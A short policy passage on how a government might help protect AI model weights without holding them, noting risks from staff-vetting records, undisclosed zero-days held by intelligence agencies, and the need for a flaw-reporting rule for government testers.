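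The government can avoid most of these problems by helping to protect model weights without holding them, but this approach has problems of its own. Vetting an AI company's staff would create another set of files like OPM's that a foreign intelligence service could steal. An intelligence agency may also know of a zero-day in a developer's systems and not disclose it because the agency uses the same flaw against other targets. A developer that relies on government testers would need a rule requiring them to report any flaw that exposes its weights.
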